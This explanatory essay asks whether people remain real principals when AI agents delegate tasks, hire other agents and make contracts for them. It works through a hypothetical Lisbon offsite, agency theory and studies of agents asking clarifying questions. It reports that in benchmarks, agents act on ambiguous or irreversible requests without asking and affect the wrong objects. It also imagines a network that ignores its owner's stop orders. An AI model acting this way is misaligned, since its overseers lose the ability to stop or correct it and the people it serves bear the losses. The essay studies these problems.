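# Can people stay in charge when AI agents delegate, negotiate and contract on their behalf?

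## How a request becomes a network of agents and contracts

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built on a language model, that takes a goal, works out the steps for itself and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account. Its principal is the person or organization that it acts for and that has the right to direct it. An agent can split a large task and hand parts of it to other agents. The agent that splits the task is an orchestrator, and the agents that take the parts are its sub-agents, whether it creates them or hires them from someone else. A sub-agent can split its own part in the same way. The sequence of hand-overs from the principal to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain.

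Some researchers want AI agents to handle a good deal of ordinary business. People would state what they want, and agents would arrange the rest by creating helpers, hiring outsiders and making agreements in their name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a detailed version. In the paper's sense, delegating means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work, as well as dividing a job into pieces. It is an open question whether the person who made the request would still direct the arrangement or only pay for it.

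Suppose Ana, who runs a company of 40 people, asks her assistant, agent A, for "a three-day offsite in Lisbon in May, under €30,000, somewhere people will like". A creates agent B to find the venue. B hires an outside broker agent, C. C hires agent D, and D pays a non-refundable deposit of €8,000 to a hotel. One of Ana's employees needs step-free access, which Ana never mentioned, and the hotel doesn't have it.

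Nothing in this story requires a malfunction, but it does require a particular kind of software. An ordinary booking site would have done only what its form allowed. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". (A process is the operating system's unit for a running program.) He contrasts agents with software that keeps a cluster of servers in a desired state. That software acts without prompting, but every correction it makes follows a rule that a developer wrote beforehand, whereas an agent generates its course of action after it receives the goal. Foster grants that persistence, autonomy, goal-direction and work in open environments all have precedents, and that permissions, interfaces and computing budgets still limit what an agent can do.

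For Ana, the difference is that no developer wrote down the steps that led to the deposit, so nobody could have read the plan in advance. Foster also points out that a process can start child processes, but the concept of a process doesn't include goals or authority tied to goals. An operating system can list which process started which without recording what any of them was for.

### Announcement, bid, award

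The way B finds C goes back to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). Smith designed it for networks of computers that solve a problem together without central control, and demonstrated it on a simulated system of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. The machine that hands out a task is the manager, and the machine that does the task is the contractor. These roles apply only within one contract, so a contractor that splits its task and passes on the pieces becomes the manager for those pieces.

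In Smith's worked example, machine 25 needs sensor data from a certain area. It broadcasts an announcement with four entries: a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (having a sensor and being in the area), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Machine 42 answers with its position and a list of three sensors. Machine 25 sends an award that names two of them. Machine 42, now the contractor, then sends interim and final reports. Machine 25, the manager, can send a termination message at any time, and the contractor then stops the task and all its outstanding subcontracts.

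The contractor and manager select each other. The contractor selects for the nearest manager, while the manager selects for a good spread of sensors of different types, and Smith considers it an advantage that the protocol accommodates both criteria. But all his machines work on one shared problem without paying each other, and none would benefit from overstating what its sensors can do.

Tomašev and colleagues keep Smith's skeleton and add bargaining, prices and binding contracts. Applied to Ana's request, their design would run roughly as follows.

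1. A splits the request into parts such as venue, travel and programme. It should go on splitting until someone can verify the outcome of each part precisely, a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition". It may draft several alternative splits and collect estimates of success, cost and duration for each.
2. B, which has the venue part, advertises it on a market hub where agents and people offer their services. The advertisement states roles, resource limits, how often to report and which certificates a bidder must hold. A central register of all agents would be simpler, but the three authors doubt that it would scale.
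3. C and its competitors submit bids. B checks their certificates and weighs cost against speed, quality and privacy.
4. B and C negotiate before either commits. Smith's machines had fixed slots to fill in. Language models can discuss the terms in ordinary sentences, and the purpose is to fit "inferred user preferences" to what the market offers. B is bargaining over what it takes Ana to want.
5. They conclude a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. It pairs each requirement with a way of verifying it, sets penalties for breach, and protects C as well, for instance with compensation if B cancels. It also fixes how much freedom C has. C may have to follow a narrow specification, or it may be free to set sub-goals and hire others, which amounts to "delegating the act of delegation itself".
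6. C does the work, here by hiring D, and reports on the agreed schedule. If D stops responding or misses its targets, C can reassign the task.
7. B checks the result by inspecting it directly, or relies on an outside auditor, a cryptographic proof or a consensus procedure.
8. A successful check closes the task, releases C's payment and updates C's reputation.

Ana can end up with the wrong hotel even if all these steps succeed. The check compares the hotel with the requirements in the contract, which don't include step-free access, so C still gets its fee and a better reputation.

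The design does address vague requests. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, typically need a person to specify what counts as good and to give feedback over several rounds. So a careful A would ask Ana what she means by "somewhere people will like". It would have no such cue to ask about access, because whether a building has steps is objective and easy to check, but was never on the list of things to check.

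C's fee is paid only after verification, but the €8,000 deposit leaves Ana's account while the work is still going on, and a failed check does not bring it back. A termination message like Smith's would not help either, because the hotel is not a machine on the network. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter controls on irreversible acts, including financial trades and outgoing emails. One such control is a payment mandate, a recorded grant of authority that could have capped D's spending.

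### Different owners

Smith's machines had a common purpose, but B is supposed to serve Ana, while C serves whoever owns the broker. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, described systems in which programs normally belong to different owners, pursue different goals and deal with each other through market mechanisms. They called these systems agoric, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

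In their sketch, the owners of storage and processor time charge the programs that use them. Those programs pass the cost on to the programs they serve, perhaps with a royalty on top, and the end user pays for everything, directly or indirectly. No program needs a view of the whole system. Each only has to sell its output for more than its inputs cost, because prices reflect demand across the rest of the system.

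They predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Following the economist Ronald Coase, who had asked why firms exist if markets work so well, they noted that advertising, negotiating and keeping accounts all cost something, and that for small transactions these costs exceed the gain. Tomašev and colleagues similarly let short, low-stakes, predictable tasks skip the whole procedure. In the Lisbon story, A and B form an island because A writes B's instructions without any bargaining, and trade begins with C.

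Miller and Drexler saw it as an advantage of markets that they can produce orderly systems "beyond the ability of any individual to plan, implement, or understand". Consumer choice, they argued, would keep these systems serving human purposes. On that view, Ana controls the network as a shopper controls a supermarket's suppliers, by buying or not buying. That seems adequate for processor time, where one second is as good as another and a disappointed user can switch at once. It seems much weaker for an offsite that she buys once, partly pays for in advance and can't really judge until 40 people have arrived.

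### Agents that create agents

A chain can grow by hiring or by spawning, in which an agent starts a new agent and writes its instructions. In a simple version described on Microsoft's developer blog, the parent agent fills in a blueprint, a small program turns it into the child's standing instructions, and the child returns its results to the parent. The agents share no memory. One advantage is speed, since four children working in parallel finished in 38 seconds, compared with more than two minutes one after another. If A works like this, B knows Ana's wishes only as far as A happened to include them in the blueprint.

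When should an agent spawn? Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, a framework for small language models, give an explicit rule. Before any work starts, the software scores the request $q$ for complexity on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$C(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i f_i(q)$$

The five factors $f_i$ are the length of the request (weight 0.15), the number of separate requirements (0.25), and the breadth of subject matter, the tools needed and the depth of reasoning (0.20 each). The procedure then goes like this:

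1. If the score is below 7.0, a single agent does the task.
2. At 7.0 or above, the model splits the task and records which parts depend on which. Independent parts run at the same time, and dependent parts run in order.
3. Above 9.0, a manager agent assigns the parts to specialised sub-agents and combines their results.

Ana's request has 13 words, which earns it 2 points out of 10 for length. The software estimates the number of requirements by counting questions, conjunctions, semicolons and numbered items, and her sentence has none. Even if the request got the highest possible scores on the other three factors, its total would be 6.1, so the software would give the whole offsite to one agent. The formula measures how complicated the wording is, but a request like Ana's is short because it leaves so much out. To produce the chain in the example, A must therefore either first expand her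 sentence into a plan or let the language model decide whether to spawn agents, as in Microsoft's version.

Designers also need to stop agents from spawning new agents indefinitely, so they cap the number of levels, often at three. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), where every sub-agent has the same power to spawn as its parent, uses three as the default. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a system for long programming tasks, proposes stopping at parent, child and grandchild because deeper hierarchies risk more coordination overhead. Even within that limit, AgentSpawn's average token use per task was 54% higher than a single agent's (tokens are the units of text that a model processes).

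A depth limit restrains less than it seems to. It caps the number of levels but not how many agents each agent can start. If every agent starts five others, three levels hold 31 agents and four hold 156. The limit also binds only the agents inside the system that enforces it. A, B, C and D make four levels, one more than *AgentSpawn* would permit, but a limit in A's software would not have stopped them because C runs on someone else's software, where the count starts over.

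### What runs today

Delegation inside one company's own system is common, at least in software work. The largest figures come from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This figure doesn't show how many of those agents other agents had started.

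According to the same post, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. This is level AL4 on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Mint reports that Anthropic found no area at AL5. Anthropic produced the ratings itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the August figure is much too high, the rise over six months would still be steep.

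An engineer who gives Claude a high-level prompt is in a position similar to Ana's but, unlike her, has the advantages of being an expert in the work and of using agents that all belong to the engineer's employer.

Agents are used less extensively outside the AI laboratories. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed organisations and found that 57% use them for work with several stages, but only 16% for processes that span several teams. Another Anthropic study, which The Decoder covered in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through the company's public API. Few of these systems organise themselves. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation among today's sub-agents as "hard-coded and highly constrained". According to *From Skills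 to Talent* (2026), some current orchestration software fixes the team in advance, which works badly for unfamiliar projects, and the rest lets agents negotiate freely, with no guarantee that they will reach agreement.

So Ana could have A and B now. Moving from B to C requires strangers' agents that advertise, bid and sign contracts with one another. The market hubs in *Intelligent AI Delegation* are a proposal, and most existing systems are research prototypes. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes one from Harvard in which 10 to 17 agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, with no central controller. After practice, the group reached 57% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, against 51.9% for a single agent built on the same model. But one team of researchers wrote the market's rules, the money was not real, and no agent had an outside owner to earn a commission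 for.

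## What makes a person a principal in more than name

The agents in the Lisbon example work for Ana and spend her money. In everyday speech that makes her their principal, whether or not she directs them. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have studied what happens when one party acts for another, but they had different problems in mind, and they would give different answers about Ana.

### Lawyers, economists and philosophers

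In law, the principal's right to control the agent is central to their relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American case law. Both sides must agree that the agent will "act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". According to the official commentary, this control is always incomplete, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". The agent owes the principal loyalty, care and relevant information. Whatever the agent does within its authority binds the principal, even if she would have decided otherwise.

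To economists, a principal is anyone who relies on another party's work without being able to observe it fully, even without an agreement or a right to give orders. As Kolt explains, an employer can't be sure before hiring how good a candidate is, and may not find out afterwards how well the employee worked. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent's work gives her. When the agent is human, economists usually trace this loss to self-interest. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but the loss also occurs when an agent faithfully pursues a badly specified objective.

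The philosophical notion comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed one. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of that process and arrived at two necessary conditions:

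- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, and it would have acted differently if these had been different.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects.

Good results don't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, an agent might book only accessible hotels for years because it favours new buildings, which happen to have lifts. It would book Ana an inaccessible hotel the first time it chose an old one.

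Tracing can fail when the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility belong to different people. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

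Now consider the €8,000 deposit that agent D pays to the hotel. Is Ana D's principal?

To an economist, Ana is clearly D's principal, because the money and the offsite are hers and she can't see what D does. A lawyer would hesitate, because Ana never agreed to D, and D, as a program, can't agree to anything or owe her a duty. At most, the company behind it can. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, gives a similar example in which a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent serves the traveller's interests, but in law the traveller is at best a third party, the customer on the other side of the deal. Ana's position depends on whether the broker behind C undertook to represent her or merely sold her a service, and she has probably never read the terms that would settle this.

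On the philosophical account, the payment could be under meaningful human control even if Ana had no part in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators, and its acts can trace back to someone other than the user. Suppose an engineer at the broker knows that D pays deposits before anyone checks for step-free access, and accepts that she must answer complaints about it. Suppose also that D reliably follows the broker's policy. Tracing then holds. Tracking may hold too, depending on whether the employee's need is among the relevant reasons, which is a moral question that the definition leaves open. So Ana could be D's principal in economics but only a customer in law, and have no part in controlling a system that other people control quite well.

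### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The model is easiest to follow through the example of Ana choosing a venue.

1. Several venues look alike at the outset. One would suit Ana best, one would suit the agent best, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick at random.
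2. Ana investigates. With probability $E$ she learns everything about the venues, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability $e$.
3. If Ana is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends.
4. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its favourite. Ana approves, because on average this brings her a fraction $\alpha$ of her best result, while a blind choice could turn out much worse.
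5. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The number $\alpha$ measures how far their interests agree. For a software agent, a value below 1 can reflect either selfishness or an imperfect understanding of what Ana wants.

With the value of the best venue set to 1 and the cost of investigating left out, Ana can expect

$$E + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha$$

and the agent in effect decides in a share $(1-E)e$ of cases. Take a good agent, with $e = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. If Ana is informed 80% of the time, she can expect 0.97, and the agent decides 19% of cases. If she is informed only 5% of the time, she can expect 0.86, and the agent decides 90%. Her benefit falls by about a ninth while the share of cases that she decides falls from 80% to 5%, and she keeps the right to overrule the agent throughout. A person can be served almost as well while deciding almost nothing.

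Ana has little reason to resist this. Going from complete ignorance ($E = 0$) to complete knowledge ($E = 1$) would add only $1 - e\alpha$, or 0.145, to her expected benefit. With a poor agent ($e = \alpha = 0.5$), it would add 0.75. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates until the burden of investigating a little more equals the benefit, so she investigates less as her agent gets better.

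Overseeing more agents lowers $E$ further. Suppose Ana has $m$ agents on separate tasks of equal value, and the cost $g$ of overseeing them depends on the total attention $mE$ that she gives them. She then stops investigating at the point where

$$1 - e\alpha = g'(mE)$$

The left side doesn't contain $m$, so if $e$ stays the same, Ana's total attention does too, and each agent gets an equal share of it. If she is informed 80% of the time about one agent, she will be informed 5% of the time about each of sixteen. How many agents people can really keep up with has to be measured. Urgency has a similar effect. In the model, the sooner a proposal loses its value, the sooner the principal stops checking and approves it.

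Ana makes as many decisions with sixteen agents as she did with one, but they are now a small part of what happens in her name. With one agent, she decided 0.8 cases on average and could expect 0.97. With sixteen, she still decides 0.8 on average and can expect 13.8 in total, but the agents now decide 14.4.

In the full model, $e$ rises as $E$ falls, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him makes less effort. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best with an overloaded boss, whose lack of time makes a promise not to interfere credible. This may not carry over to software. If an agent works equally hard whether or not Ana checks it, checking less reduces her control without increasing the agent's initiative. An outside broker, whose owner chooses how much computing time to spend on her request, may behave more like the human subordinate.

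A more serious simplification is that the agent's favourite venue never harms Ana. At worst it brings her nothing, whereas the Lisbon hotel cost her €8,000. Being uninformed does her little harm only if the agent's mistakes are mild. Suppose that $\alpha$ is the chance that Ana and the agent favour the same venue, and that each mismatch loses her five times what a match gains her. Her expected payoff is then 0.88 if she is informed 80% of the time, but only 0.41 if she is informed 5% of the time.

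Aghion and Tirole point out that if some proposals would harm an uninformed principal, she can still refuse to approve any proposal until the agent shows her verifiable evidence that it isn't one of the harmful ones. Ana can insist on proof of step-free access without knowing Lisbon's hotels, but she has to think to ask for it.

### Five conditions

Ana's right to decide may have no practical effect, and humans can control a system very well without Ana being one of them. A test for her has to combine the legal, economic and philosophical notions and apply them to her in particular. The five conditions below are an attempt at such a test, though none of the works discussed here proposes them as a set.

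1. Authorship. The goal comes from her, and so do the choices she would care about, or at least the choice to leave them to someone else.
2. Fidelity. What the agents do depends on her reasons and would change if her reasons changed.
3. Knowledge. She knows what the agents are doing and what they can do, or can find out while it still matters.
4. Power to stop or redirect. She can halt the work or change its course at a bearable cost.
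5. Answerability. She accepts that others may hold her to account for what she set in motion, and for each part of the work some identifiable person does answer.

A principal's authorship comes from the agreement that creates the legal relationship. Authorship can't require her to choose every step. Chai and Railton note in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that a driverless taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action on the way.

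Fidelity corresponds to the duty of loyalty in law, $\alpha$ in economics and tracking in philosophy. Tracking is the strictest of the three, because $\alpha$ measures only how good the results are, and the wolf classifier got excellent results without tracking.

Knowledge corresponds to $E$, to the legal agent's duty to inform, and to the understanding that tracing requires. It can conflict with the power to stop. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ a lot from his boss's has a reason to withhold information that she would use to overrule him. If C's owner earns a commission on one hotel, Ana's veto gives the owner a motive to show her fewer alternatives.

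The power to stop an agent has two parts, which may belong to different people. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, from shutting it down, which ends its operation. A customer may be able to revoke the mandate while a vendor controls the shutdown. The power also depends on how expensive it is to reverse a decision. When reversal is expensive, Aghion and Tirole's principal lets a mistake stand unless the loss is substantial.

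Principals are answerable when an agent's acts can be traced to them and the law binds them to the acts they authorised. Who pays when something goes wrong is a separate question of liability.

All five are matters of degree, and they can hold for one decision but not the next. Ana may be a full principal for the budget but hardly one for the choice of broker.

### Four hard cases

A director who signs whatever her staff put in front of her has the power to stop any document and is answerable for every one. But she doesn't know what she is signing, so she never has a reason to refuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a military operator whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on to argue that a human presence "in the loop" isn't sufficient for control. Aghion and Tirole give an example closer to office life, that of external examiners who take no interest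 in a thesis until it arrives on their desk and then usually have to accept it for lack of time.

The director could become more than a signatory without reading everything. She would be a principal on the few points that matter most to her if she refused to sign without evidence on them. Agents in a chain can also be mere signatories. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents that carry out any request safety filters don't block may pass a misunderstanding down the chain without examining it.

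A network that serves its owner perfectly but that she can't stop is a more puzzling case. She may still want to stop it, because people change their minds. If the network tracks her current reasons, it will stop when she wants it to, so she can stop it after all. If it doesn't, it serves the wishes she had when she launched it, and the service gets worse as her wishes change. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, argued in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must first be certain they have given it the right purpose.

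This argument doesn't cover a network that halts whenever halting would be good for its owner and ignores her orders the rest of the time. The service she gets never becomes worse, but the network is more like a guardian than an agent.

If Ana can stop the network but doesn't understand it, she will struggle to know when to stop it. She can react to a bank statement or a complaint from the hotel, but by then the deposit is gone. Stopping the network can also do damage, for instance by leaving only half of her staff with flights. A crude rule, such as halting everything when spending reaches €30,000, makes her a principal only over the budget. If the vendor's engineers understand the network well, it may be under meaningful human control, but the engineers have that control, not Ana. Shareholders who can sell their shares but can't follow the company's business are in a somewhat similar position.

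A patient under anaesthetic seems to be a counterexample to the list, since she knows nothing and can stop nothing, yet few people would say that she is a patient in name only. She chose the operation after hearing what it involved. Tracing takes earlier choices of this kind into account. A drunk driver who causes an accident is in no state to control the car, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace the responsibility back to the driver's decision to drink. They also discuss a pilot whose plane has a system that takes over to avoid collisions. Before using it, the pilot ought to check, or have someone else check, that it will allow him to do what he should. Designers have a duty to make such a check possible.

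The conditions therefore apply to an undertaking as a whole, and a person can meet some of them in advance or through someone else. The surgeon watches the operation and can stop it on the patient's behalf. The patient answers for the choice to have the operation, and the surgeon answers for how it goes. But prior agreement doesn't excuse every loss of control. An operation has a known purpose, lasts a few hours and is done by someone the patient can name. If Ana approves a standing network that will hire strangers for years, she can foresee very little of what she is agreeing to.

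### Is it enough to be well served?

One view is that Ana has nothing to complain about as long as the results are good, which is how people already treat taxi rides. The formula in Aghion and Tirole's model counts only results, and by that measure sixteen tasks at 0.86 are far better than one at 0.97. On this view, the five conditions are only means to good service, and someone with a better guarantee of it could do without them.

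Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system that doesn't respond to human reasons is not under meaningful human control, even if it is efficient and achieves worthy goals. They compare it to a person acting under the influence of a powerful drug. But they are concerned with responsibility, especially where life and physical integrity are at stake, so their argument doesn't show that Ana loses anything when a well-behaved network picks her hotel.

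People seem to care about who decides. Aghion and Tirole observe that choices about clothing, hair and life outside work often matter a great deal to employees, although leaving those choices to them has little effect on how hard they work. Their model can explain this without assuming that anyone values deciding, since a boss might choose things the employee dislikes. A test of whether people value deciding in itself has to hold the result constant.

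If A picks exactly the hotel that Ana would have picked, and she didn't want the bother of choosing, it is hard to say what she has lost. Kolt mentions another task that people may hand to AI agents, an uncomfortable conversation with a colleague. Even if the agent used the same words that Ana would have used, the colleague could feel cheated, because part of the point was that Ana should find the words and face the reaction. Adding a bonus to the formula for every decision that Ana makes herself doesn't seem to capture this, because it treats deciding as one more pleasure to weigh against a nicer hotel, and she wouldn't enjoy the conversation at all. Deciding does seem to matter in itself, but much more for some acts than for others.

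A different worry about the guardian-like network is that Ana would lose the option to step in, even if no result ever got worse. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a boss who approves a proposal because she doesn't know enough to judge it from one who knows enough but leaves minor matters to her staff. Both may decide equally little, but the second could step in tomorrow. Someone who counts only results can't count losing that option as a loss. Others will think the option is the main thing that separates a principal from a ward. The five conditions favour the latter view, since they include the power to stop whether or not the principal ever needs it.

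Even someone who cares only about service has a reason to keep deciding some things. The figure of 0.86 depends on $\alpha$ being 0.9, and Ana needs a way to check that. She can notice the agent recommending something she wouldn't choose only when both are informed and prefer different venues, which happens in a share $Ee(1-\alpha)$ of cases. That is about one case in 13 if she is informed 80% of the time, but one in 210 if she is informed 5% of the time. If the agent then got much worse and $\alpha$ dropped to 0.7, her expected benefit in the 5% case would fall from 0.86 to 0.68, but she would still see only one or two disagreements in a hundred decisions. Some failures become obvious afterwards, as the lack of step-free access did, but she may never find out that a hotel was duller or more expensive than the one she would have picked.

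## What a high-level intent leaves undecided

Whether Ana meets the first condition, authorship, depends on what happens to the choices her request leaves open. Her request is a high-level intent, which means it states what she wants but leaves the means, and part of the goal, to the agent. It sets the offsite's length, city, month and maximum price. Someone has to decide everything else, and economists have thought a good deal about who decides what an agreement leaves out.

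### Cases that nobody wrote down

No contract covers every case, because the parties can't foresee everything and can't always prove to a court what happened. A company that rents a machine may agree on the hours and the price without considering whether it is allowed to modify the machine. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on such gaps. In their account, owning the machine means holding the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

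*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies the idea of incomplete contracts to AI, as Hadfield had done earlier with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Designers can't specify the right behaviour for every situation, so the objective they give an AI system is like an incomplete contract. A shopper who sends an agent to buy something has the same problem, because she can't rank thousands of possible purchases in advance.

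Contracts between people work in spite of their gaps because courts supply terms that the parties left out, and shared norms let each side guess what the other takes for granted. Human event planners generally ask whether anyone in the group has access needs. An agent built on a language model might ask too, since it has probably learned from plenty of event-planning checklists. But the smart contract between B and C covers only what is on its list, even if a court would have implied a term about access. Tomašev and colleagues want these contracts to allow renegotiation after unforeseen external events, but that wouldn't cover a flight of steps that was there all along.

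Ana has the formal right to make the final decision on anything her request leaves open. In practice, the first agent to encounter an open question decides it, and she finds out later, if at all. It is doubtful that even her formal right extends beyond B, because the broker owns C and decides what C does in situations the contract with B doesn't cover.

Hadfield and Koh think agents' choices will inevitably differ somewhat from people's preferences. In a large market, these mistakes may cancel out in prices if they are independent and don't lean in one direction, but they won't if many agents favour the same marketplaces. Designers choose how an agent handles gaps in its instructions, and Hadfield and Koh leave open when it should fill a gap itself rather than defer to a person.

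### Three gaps behind one missing ramp

The step-free access that Ana never mentioned could be any of three gaps, depending on what she knows and wants.

Ana may know that her colleague uses a wheelchair but not have thought to say so. The agent can recover this missing fact with one question, as long as it asks someone who knows, who may be the colleague rather than Ana.

She may also have no view yet. Suppose A shows her two hotels, a modern one near the airport with no steps, and an old palace where wheelchair users come in through the kitchen. Seeing the palace makes her want everybody to use the same door. If A had asked her beforehand what she required of an entrance, she would have had no answer.

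Or her aims may conflict. Perhaps every accessible hotel in the old town would push the offsite over €30,000, and the affordable ones are beside a motorway, where nobody will like it. Even with all the facts and options in front of her, Ana still has to decide whether to exceed the budget or accept the worse location. Tomašev and colleagues would have the agent look for a Pareto-optimal choice, meaning that no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. That eliminates hotels that are both more expensive and worse. To choose among the rest, the agent has to know how many euros a nicer place is worth to Ana, and she may never have decided that herself.

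### Working out the means can change the end

Some philosophers of practical reasoning think that people seldom fix an end first and then look for the best means. Many ends are too vague to guide a search, so people make them more specific as they go, largely by thinking about means. Ana wants an offsite, but she may never have asked herself whether it is a reward for a hard year, a chance to agree on next year's strategy or a way for new staff to meet the others. Choosing between a beach resort and a hotel with four meeting rooms would make her ask. If A chooses for her, A also decides, to some extent, what the offsite is for.

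Real travel planning often seems to go this way. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), a study that included professional travel agents, describes early planning as a stage when goals and preferences are still forming and many requirements are abstract. The travel agents didn't expect precise preferences at first. They asked clients to recount memorable moments from past trips, showed them itineraries from earlier bookings to illustrate what was feasible, and asked more questions when an answer was vague.

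How much this matters for authorship depends on what happens when Ana looks at the options. If looking only reveals what she already wanted, an agent that knew her well enough could infer it and spare her the trouble. If she makes up her mind while looking, there was no earlier wish to infer, and an agent that correctly predicted her choice would still be making it for her. Her approval afterwards would be weak evidence that she'd had the wish all along, because once A has booked the beach and everyone has enjoyed it, she may well believe that she'd had a reward in mind.

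The difficulty is with choices that Ana would care about but doesn't know she has handed over. It doesn't arise with details such as the choice of a bus company, or when people knowingly let someone else decide part of their goal, for example by telling a friend to surprise them.

### Do agents notice, and do they ask?

The practical answer is an agent that asks when it is unsure and infers the rest well enough. Researchers have tested how well agents ask in some detail, and the results differ a lot between the three gaps.

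Missing facts are the easiest gaps to fill. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), coding agents get vague descriptions of software problems and can question a simulated user who has the full specification. Clarifying questions that the agents could act on accounted for most of the improvement, but an agent asks only if it notices that something is missing.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 computer tasks. Each task had a full set of instructions and six poorer versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which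 the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness under full instructions.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

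Ana's case is in the last row. Agents that lack the constraints finish as often as ever and rarely stop to ask, whereas agents that lack a goal usually fail to finish and sometimes ask. The zero is a harsh score, because Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules the agents had never been told, and supplied some tools in order to make breaking those rules possible. A person might have broken some of the rules too. Still, finishing a task doesn't show that an agent knew its limits.

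*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what prompts coding agents to ask a question. It uses 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. The versions vary in how clearly the instruction states the action, how exactly it identifies the object, and whether a mistake would spread to shared or live systems. The agents could act without anyone's confirmation.

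The agents asked more often as the object became harder to identify. Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, asked in 30% of runs when the action was clear, in 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and in only 50% at the vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Depending on the set-up, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which they acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary.

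Ji and colleagues think an agent can easily ask about an unclear object, because it can list the candidates and let the user choose. They think a vague intention gives the agent nothing definite to ask about, and that when a request is dangerous, the problem isn't a missing fact. An agent that followed this pattern, like A, would ask Ana which of two hotels with the same name she meant, but might never ask what the offsite was for.

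Some of this looks fixable, because how often an agent asks for input varies with the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked the user a question in 1.7% of runs, while Haiku 4.5 did so in roughly 40%. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but in 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit way to put a question to the user.

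Asking users more questions won't help much when they haven't formed a preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, sort product features by what buyers need before they can form a preference. For price or size, a question is enough. Other features require examples, and some require an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and all 25 wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation, though the study didn't test whether those preferences lasted. People also differed in which features they could judge unaided, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features that need examples or an explanation.

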